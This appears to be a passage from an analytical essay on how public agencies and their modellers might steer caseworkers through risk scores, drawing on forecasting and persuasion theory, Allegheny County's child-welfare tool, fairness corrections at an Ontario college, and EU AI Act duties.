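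The Swiss display also falls short of Zezulka and Genin's tests, because it measured success only in months of employment. Around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% chose lasting employment and 25% a quick return to work. The display therefore left out the outcome that the largest group cared about most. Counterfactual prediction still requires someone to make a value judgement about which outcomes to estimate.

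### False estimates that nobody tests

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse this kind of prediction mathematically. A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each decision. It can be correct when no single forecast can. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid outbreak is above 50%, and distancing would prevent an outbreak that would otherwise happen. Any single forecast will be wrong, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it.

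The modeller may still give a wrong answer. Suppose she wants B to get the place and knows that the adviser will give it to whoever benefits more. She reports B's figures correctly but claims that the course would cut A's risk only from 80% to 79%. The adviser picks B. In such cases, 80% of the clients like A and 48% of the clients like B become long-term unemployed, as she predicted. The false figure of 79% is never tested, because the clients like A don't take the course.

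A forecaster with no interest in the result can still have an incentive to misreport if her pay depends on accuracy. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the chance of a good outcome is 50% under one option and 25% under another, and the decision-maker picks the option with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, her expected squared error is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the better option, the decision-maker picks the worse one, which is easier to predict, and her expected error drops to about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy can't guarantee correct forecasts when the forecasts affect decisions.

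One proposed remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, but this requires a shared idea of a good result, which modellers and caseworkers may lack. Another is to have forecasters compete with each other. A third is to give every option some chance of being chosen and give extra weight to the rarer choices. If 5% of clients like A got the course by lottery, the agency would see that 60% of them became long-term unemployed, not 79%. It would need about 33 clients assigned this way to expose the false estimate by the earlier standard, so it would have to wait for about 650 clients like A.

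Zezulka and Genin recommend that modellers sincerely report their best estimates. Their proposal tells a sincere modeller what to report, but reporting two numbers instead of one doesn't make it harder for an insincere modeller to skew them.

### A rule that the modeller can't change

The cheap-talk results in an earlier section depend on the agency being free to say anything once it has seen a case. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender (here, the agency) that must choose a reporting rule in advance, show it to the receiver and follow it.

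Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. In employment terms, suppose that 30% of clients would benefit from a course and the agency can tell which ones. The agency wants to enrol as many people as possible, but a caseworker enrols a client only if she thinks he has at least a 50% chance of benefiting. Without further information, she enrols nobody.

Take 1,000 clients, of whom 300 would benefit. The agency publishes a rule that it will flag all 300 of them, along with three sevenths of the other 700, chosen at random. That makes 600 flags, and half of them are for clients who would benefit:

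P(benefit | flag) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

The caseworker knows the rule, so she correctly reads each flag as a 50% chance that the client would benefit. That is just enough for her, and she enrols all 600, even though she knows that 70% of clients wouldn't benefit and that the agency designed the rule to fill courses.

The agency can't do better than 600. If the caseworker reasons correctly, her estimates must average 30% across all clients, whatever the agency tells her. Her estimates for flagged clients must average at least 50%, and those for the others can't go below zero, so the agency can flag at most 60% of clients.

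| What the caseworker receives | Clients enrolled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No information, or flags without a binding rule | 0 | 700 |
| Everything the agency knows | 300 | 1,000 |
| Flags under the published rule | 600 | 700 |

The first and last rows differ because of commitment. A binding rule fixes what a flag means before any client arrives. Without one, the caseworker ignores the flags, because an agency that only wants to fill its courses would flag everyone. Kamenica and Lin (2024) confirm in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the judge always acquits in the cheap-talk version of the prosecutor's case.

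So Zezulka and Genin's claim that openness about steering would make scores unusable doesn't hold in general. The caseworker here fully knows the agency's motives and still follows the flags because she can work out what they mean.

### When the rule is believable

Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic in some settings, such as when a school adopts a grading policy or when medical researchers must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) notes that concern for reputation can sometimes achieve nearly the same result.

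A caseworker may be able to check only part of the rule. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a receiver who sees how often each message appears but not which cases get it. Our adviser could count flags and confirm that about 60% of clients have one, but the agency could still flag a different set of 600 clients.

Whether the agency would swap clients depends on its motives. An agency that cares only about filling courses gains nothing by swapping, so its rule is believable. So is the rule of an agency that also prefers to enrol clients who benefit. But suppose the agency wants its courses to have a good placement record, and the clients who don't benefit are people who would find work anyway. It would rather enrol those clients, so it could remove the flags from all 300 clients who would benefit and flag 600 of the other 700. The total would still be 600, but every flag would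 be false. A caseworker who understood this incentive would ignore the flags from the start. Lin and Liu show that no useful information can be communicated in a case with this structure.

The agency's best rule also treats identical clients differently. Of the 700 who wouldn't benefit, 300 get a flag by chance and 400 don't. Kamenica and Lin prove more generally that, when the possible facts and decisions are limited in number, being able to commit helps the sender exactly when the sender's best rule involves chance, apart from exceptional cases. If the agency had to treat identical clients alike, its best published rule would be to reveal everything, and 300 clients would enrol. A public agency with a duty of equal treatment might find the random flags hard to defend.

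### Is a published rule still steering?

The agency is steering the caseworker, even though each flag is accurate and nobody has deceived her. It chose the flagging rule for the decisions the rule would produce, when it could have told her exactly who would benefit.

She also gains nothing from the flags. With them she makes 700 correct decisions out of 1,000, the same as with no information, and 300 clients spend time on courses that don't help them. Unlike the caseworkers in Graz, she has no discovery to react to, but she has good reason to resent an agency that knows which flags are useful and won't tell her.

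The flags also fail Zezulka and Genin's tests. The agency tailored them to a caseworker who enrols clients with a 50% chance of benefiting. A colleague who wants to be 60% sure would enrol none of the 600 flagged clients, although half of them would benefit. If Harry and Doris had to choose between two flagged clients, they couldn't use the flags to discuss which one to enrol. This tailoring also makes the agency's plan fragile. If caseworkers wanted to be 51% sure, enrolment would drop from 600 to zero until the agency published a new rule.

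An agency could instead bind itself to publish its best estimates of each client's risk with and without a course. That would combine the two approaches, since counterfactual prediction defines what to report and commitment gives caseworkers a reason to believe it. Some agencies would gain from this promise, such as the one in the earlier cheap-talk example that wanted only slightly less support for clients than the adviser did. But the agency with courses to fill would enrol 300 clients under the promise instead of 600, so it has no reason to make it unless required to.

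## What working arrangements help modellers and caseworkers cooperate?

Even when an agency publishes its best estimates, its risk scores will sometimes change, and caseworkers will have to guess why. Some fairly ordinary office procedures could reduce the guessing, and Allegheny County has tried several of them.

### Explaining a shift

If scores have shifted for innocent reasons, the agency can prevent mistaken suspicion with a notice showing how much each cause contributed. Suppose the share of our adviser's clients labelled high risk rises from 30% to 40%. The modeller runs last year's model on this year's clients, with the old cut-off of 60%, and labels 33% of them high risk, so changes in the clients account for three of the ten points. She then runs the new model with the old cut-off and gets 36%, so the change of model accounts for another three. Lowering the cut-off to 55%, which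 is a policy change, adds the last four. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, so the agency should always use the same order.

When Allegheny County replaced its screening tool in 2018, it published separate accounts of the changes to the outcome, the data, the policy and the statistical method. It also corrected an earlier report that, 77% to 78% of the time, the first version gave a higher score to a child who had the predicted outcome than to one who didn't. That figure was too high because siblings had ended up in both the data for building the model and the data for testing it. The figure for the second version was 76%, so without the correction a reader would have thought the new model was worse.

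The county redesigned the screeners' screen to signal that the model was "new and improved". Screeners therefore knew to expect different scores, but not why a particular family's score might differ. Because the county changed everything in one release, no screener could have worked out which change was responsible. Making one change at a time would have helped.

Some agencies explain a change only after people complain. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed public-sector models in five countries. One tax agency's new model correctly identified deductions that the agency had often wrongly allowed in earlier years. Many taxpayers phoned to complain, and the agency had to build a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each client.

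A notice explaining a shift in scores reassures caseworkers only if publishing a false one is risky for the agency. In the earlier calculation, an adviser who sees an unexplained shift puts the chance of steering at one third. Suppose honest agencies explain nine shifts in ten and steering agencies explain none. An explained shift then shows that the agency is not steering, and an unexplained one raises the chance of steering to 83%. But if steering agencies always invent an explanation, the chance of steering after an explained shift is 36%, slightly higher than without notices. Someone outside the modelling team therefore has to be able to rerun both models to check the explanation.

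### Keeping the policy outside the score

An agency that wants more women on its courses can change the cut-off instead of the scores. Our adviser would see an unaltered score of 50% for the woman returning from childcare, along with a written policy of offering such women a course from 45% and everyone else from 55%. She might think the policy unfair, but she would have no reason to doubt the score. The modeller would also have no reason to adjust scores, at least if the agency is willing to defend the policy in public.

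Allegheny's high-risk and low-risk protocols give screeners a recommendation for only some referrals. When the county launched the second version, it expected the high-risk default to apply to 24% of referrals and the low-risk recommendation to 4%. For the other 72%, screeners would see only a score. Each step on the 20-point scale covers 5% of scored children, so only 15% of children score above the cut-off of 17. The share of referrals is higher because the tool uses the highest score in the family. An agency should therefore publish how many cases a cut-off affects as well as the cut-off.

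In the county's design, the protocol notice replaces the number, so screeners can't keep track of scores in the cases where the policy influences their decisions most. A scale based on rank can also hide a real change in risk. If a modeller redraws the 5% steps at each update, the same share of children will score above 17 even if every child's risk has risen.

### Showing the old score next to the new one

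For a few months after an update, the agency could display both the old and new scores. An adviser who sees 50% and 45% for the same client on the same morning knows that the client hasn't changed.

Allegheny would have struggled to do this in 2018 because the old model's data were becoming unreliable and the two versions predicted different things. Even when both scores are sound, a caseworker may keep using the one she is used to, or she may overlook the comparison altogether, as people did in the photograph experiment. The agency would do better to explain the difference in words.

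Rescoring old files is often more practical. For example, both models could score 1,000 closed files, half of them women's. With the balanced shift from an earlier section, the old model would label 175 women and 125 men as high risk, and the new one would label 225 women and 75 men. The total is 300 both times, but a table with a row for each gender would show the adviser the shift at once.

### Recording a judgement first

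Caseworkers' reactions to scores are hard to see in a record of decisions, unless the adviser enters her own estimate before the score appears and her final estimate afterwards. Say she first puts a client at 40%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%, halfway to the score. If after an update she moves only a tenth of the way, to 42%, the agency can tell that something is wrong long before any outcomes arrive. The records wouldn't show her reasons, but they would have helped the modeller in an earlier example who mistook her advisers' suspicion for a sign that her scores had become more influential.

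Writing down a view first may also make people cling to it. Douglas County's teams discussed each report before looking at the score, and the score rarely changed their minds. A modeller in a national justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that staff who combine a model with their own judgement might use its output only when it matches that judgement.

The adviser has another reason to be wary, because her two estimates show exactly how she responds to scores, which is what a modeller in Xu and Dean's model needs to know to steer her. The agency could withhold individual entries from the modellers, but even an office average would help someone steer the whole office.

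### Outcomes and overrides

Reports on what happened to past clients would give caseworkers better evidence than their impressions. Call screeners in Allegheny County had noticed a problem with the scores but had little idea of its size. In an evaluation from January 2018, later republished in Allegheny County (2019), 72% of them said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate. Over roughly the same period, the software fault meant that only 22% of displayed scores were correct.

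Such reports need a measure that staff can use. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that a model of road collisions looked almost 100% accurate because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash. Only one in five of its warnings came true, and the modeller thought people understood the model's accuracy only when it was described as a one-in-five chance. Outcomes can also mislead everybody. After a tip-off, investigators in the same force looked for human trafficking at car washes, and the model trained on their findings then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

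Caseworkers should also give modellers information, because they know things about clients that modellers don't. Allegheny County requires a written reason when a supervisor overrides the high-risk default. Out of 1,000 referrals, about 240 would trigger that default. If staff overrode it 39% of the time, as the county found with the first version's flag, modellers would get about 94 written reasons. They would get none from the 720 referrals without a default, so they would hear mainly about scores that staff thought were too high.

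Screeners' doubts about the re-referral scores helped persuade Allegheny to drop that model. Yet some staff in Kawakami and colleagues' study had given up on feedback. An override channel will also fail if staff believe managers use it to decide whom to blame.

Modellers also need to know what people did with the predictions. The head of a big-city policing project told Veale and colleagues that the model's chance of being correct "just tanked" in its first four weeks, because crime moved away from the patrols. The team started updating the model every two or three weeks with data that included where police had gone and what they had done, and by the third update it was improving. But updates that frequent would make it harder for caseworkers to tell whether the scores were steering them.

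### Choosing what to predict

Screeners worked with the re-referral scores for more than two years before the county withdrew the scores. Asking a few screeners beforehand which past cases had deserved an investigation might have exposed the problem sooner. It might also have reduced the differences over goals that give modellers a reason to steer caseworkers.

Raji and colleagues argue that agencies should openly discuss whether to put the people at highest risk first or those who would benefit most. They warn against settling the question by default when adopting an existing tool. Their example is a vulnerability score for homeless people in the United States. Many areas adopted it after the federal government required a formal way of setting priorities, although nobody had the resources to validate it widely.

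Caseworkers can also have a bad influence on which indicators a model uses. A tax analyst complained to Veale and colleagues that people lose faith in a model that lacks their favourite risk indicators before they have even looked at its results. Allegheny's modellers suspected that screeners found the first version less credible because it left out the allegations, and they included them in the second. But if a screener hears an allegation on the phone and adds it to a score that already reflects it, the screener counts it twice.

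### When nobody at the agency can open the model

Many agencies buy closed models from companies. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what an institution in that position can do about unfair scores. They worked with a public college in Ontario that uses an early warning system, software that predicts which new students won't complete their programmes so that advisers can contact them. The model is selected by a platform the college bought, and college staff can't change the selection.

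The researchers couldn't experiment on the live system, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records and treated it as closed. They tried six published corrections that alter a model's output without changing the model, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

A college adviser's main concern is how many struggling students never appear on her list. The table shows the share of students who didn't complete their programmes although the model had predicted they would succeed, before and after four of the corrections.

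| Correction | Aim | Predictions changed | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification with Bias Scores | Recognise successful women and men equally often | 4,842 | Women 56% → 84%, men 41% → 73% |
| Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction | Flag equal shares of women and men | 14,329 | Women 56% → 12%, men 41% → 12% |
| Bias Mitigation | Help the disadvantaged group (domestic or international) | 706 | International 56% → 77%, domestic 44% → 44% |
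| Reject Option | Help the disadvantaged group (domestic or international) | 1,141 | International 56% → 58%, domestic 44% → 38% |

The first correction made the model predict success for almost everyone, so most struggling students dropped off the list. It would still look like a success on a dashboard, because the share of successful students the model correctly identified rose from 96.6% to 99.8% for women and from 93.1% to 99.5% for men. The second correction found nearly all the struggling students, but it flagged about half the college. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term.

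The last two corrections assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already flagged only 8% of them, compared with 24% of domestic students, and both corrections widened that gap. The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group with the lower predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject Option cut the gap from 16 points to 9, but it now missed half of the struggling domestic students. Bias Mitigation had no effect. Of the two corrections not in the table, one changed about 1,000 predictions for each characteristic and the other changed no more than 23.

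McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on the dashboard while students' actual errors stay the same or get worse. They don't mean deliberate deception. They expect the general pattern to recur elsewhere, but not the exact error rates, which come from a replica at one college. They didn't observe how advisers would respond.

A college that applies such a correction becomes a modeller itself. Two students with the same risk score can get different labels because of their gender, and an adviser who noticed this could reasonably suspect that she was being steered. The college could explain its own correction to her, but not why the company's model scored either student as it did. It could still rescore a fixed set of old files after every update and count the changed labels and missed students in each group.

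McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts with risk-score vendors require disclosure of the training data and the choice of variables, provide for regular audits, and include a right to retraining when circumstances change. They also cite evidence that audit rights often achieve little when the vendor doesn't cooperate.

### What caseworkers hear about updates

According to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Idaho planned to pilot a child-welfare tool in January 2026 and extend it statewide in March. One module would show risk scores and indicators for new reports, another would show scores and case histories to help staff manage open cases, and a third would map family relationships. Lance McCleve, the official in charge, said the model identifies cases where maltreatment is highly likely in the near future, but he didn't specify which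 recorded event it predicts.

The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *New data tools help children move to permanent homes sooner* (2026) describes a related project, in which AI searched about 2,000 old case files for 52 indicators. Staff used to take four hours to read one file, and the software takes about 30 minutes. Staff checked the results and began applying them to real cases during statewide training. McCleve called the system "a decision help, not a decision maker". Neither account mentions how caseworkers would learn that a model had changed or confirms that the risk scores are in use.

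Allegheny County's methodology reports describe the updates to its tool in detail, but the county's current public page doesn't mention that the tool has had more than one version.

More American agencies may soon have to decide what to tell staff about updates to risk models. The federal Administration for Children and Families promotes these models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), whose summary doesn't discuss telling staff about updates. StateScoop reports that the agency is also offering $6 million for pilots, which will include training staff to use the tools responsibly.

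### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it, from the deployer, who uses it. An employment service that builds its own tool is both. For high-risk systems, three articles bear on caseworkers:

- Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, any changes the provider has planned in advance, and maintenance, including software updates.
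- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.
- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this clearly entitles a caseworker to a notice when scores shift. Under Article 13, the information goes to the agency, and it covers changes to the system, not shifts caused by new clients. Still, an agency would find it hard to argue that a caseworker can oversee a model properly if she doesn't know it has changed.

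The duties also depend on whether a tool counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. A score that decides who gets a course might count as high-risk, but one that only helps an adviser choose whom to meet first is harder to classify.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, gives the same date for Annex III systems in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Public authorities may have longer for systems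 they already use, since the 2024 text gave them until August 2030. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly provided more time.

### Does openness help people evade the policy?

Some agencies deliberately withhold details of a model from caseworkers. The analytics lead at a tax agency told Veale and colleagues that auditors who knew a model's risk indicators might investigate businesses that fitted them, instead of following the model's results. The agency could check the results for bias, but not the auditors' own version of the model. Allegheny's designers had a similar worry, which is reasonable given that some Wisconsin caseworkers raised children's ratings to increase payments. The same objection applies to change notices. If an agency announces that it has lowered a cut-off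 to get more women onto courses, advisers who dislike the policy will know which change to counteract.

The tax agency's practice suggests one way to explain a model without showing caseworkers how to manipulate its scores. The agency told auditors what the model was meant to predict, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which businesses it covered. It withheld only the indicators and individual risk profiles. To push a client over a cut-off, a caseworker has to know which entries raise the score, and she can't learn that from a notice that three of the ten points come from a new model. But a published cut-off gives her a target, so where caseworkers enter the data themselves, as in Wisconsin, the agency should check whether scores cluster just above it.

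Secrecy also protects less than agencies hope, since Allegheny's screeners worked out a good deal of their tool's logic anyway.

An adviser who understands the policy but dislikes it may still quietly override it. Openness makes this easier, so the agency may get less of what it wants than it would by secretly adjusting the scores, at least until someone noticed. But if the policy is legitimate, the agency can make it a rule, such as reserving 60% of course places for women. An adviser who disagreed would then have to break a written rule instead of just discounting a score. An agency that couldn't get such a rule approved would have trouble calling the policy legitimate. A rule is blunter than a score, though, and will sometimes give the last place to a client whom the course can't help, so advisers would still need a way to override it and someone to read their reasons.
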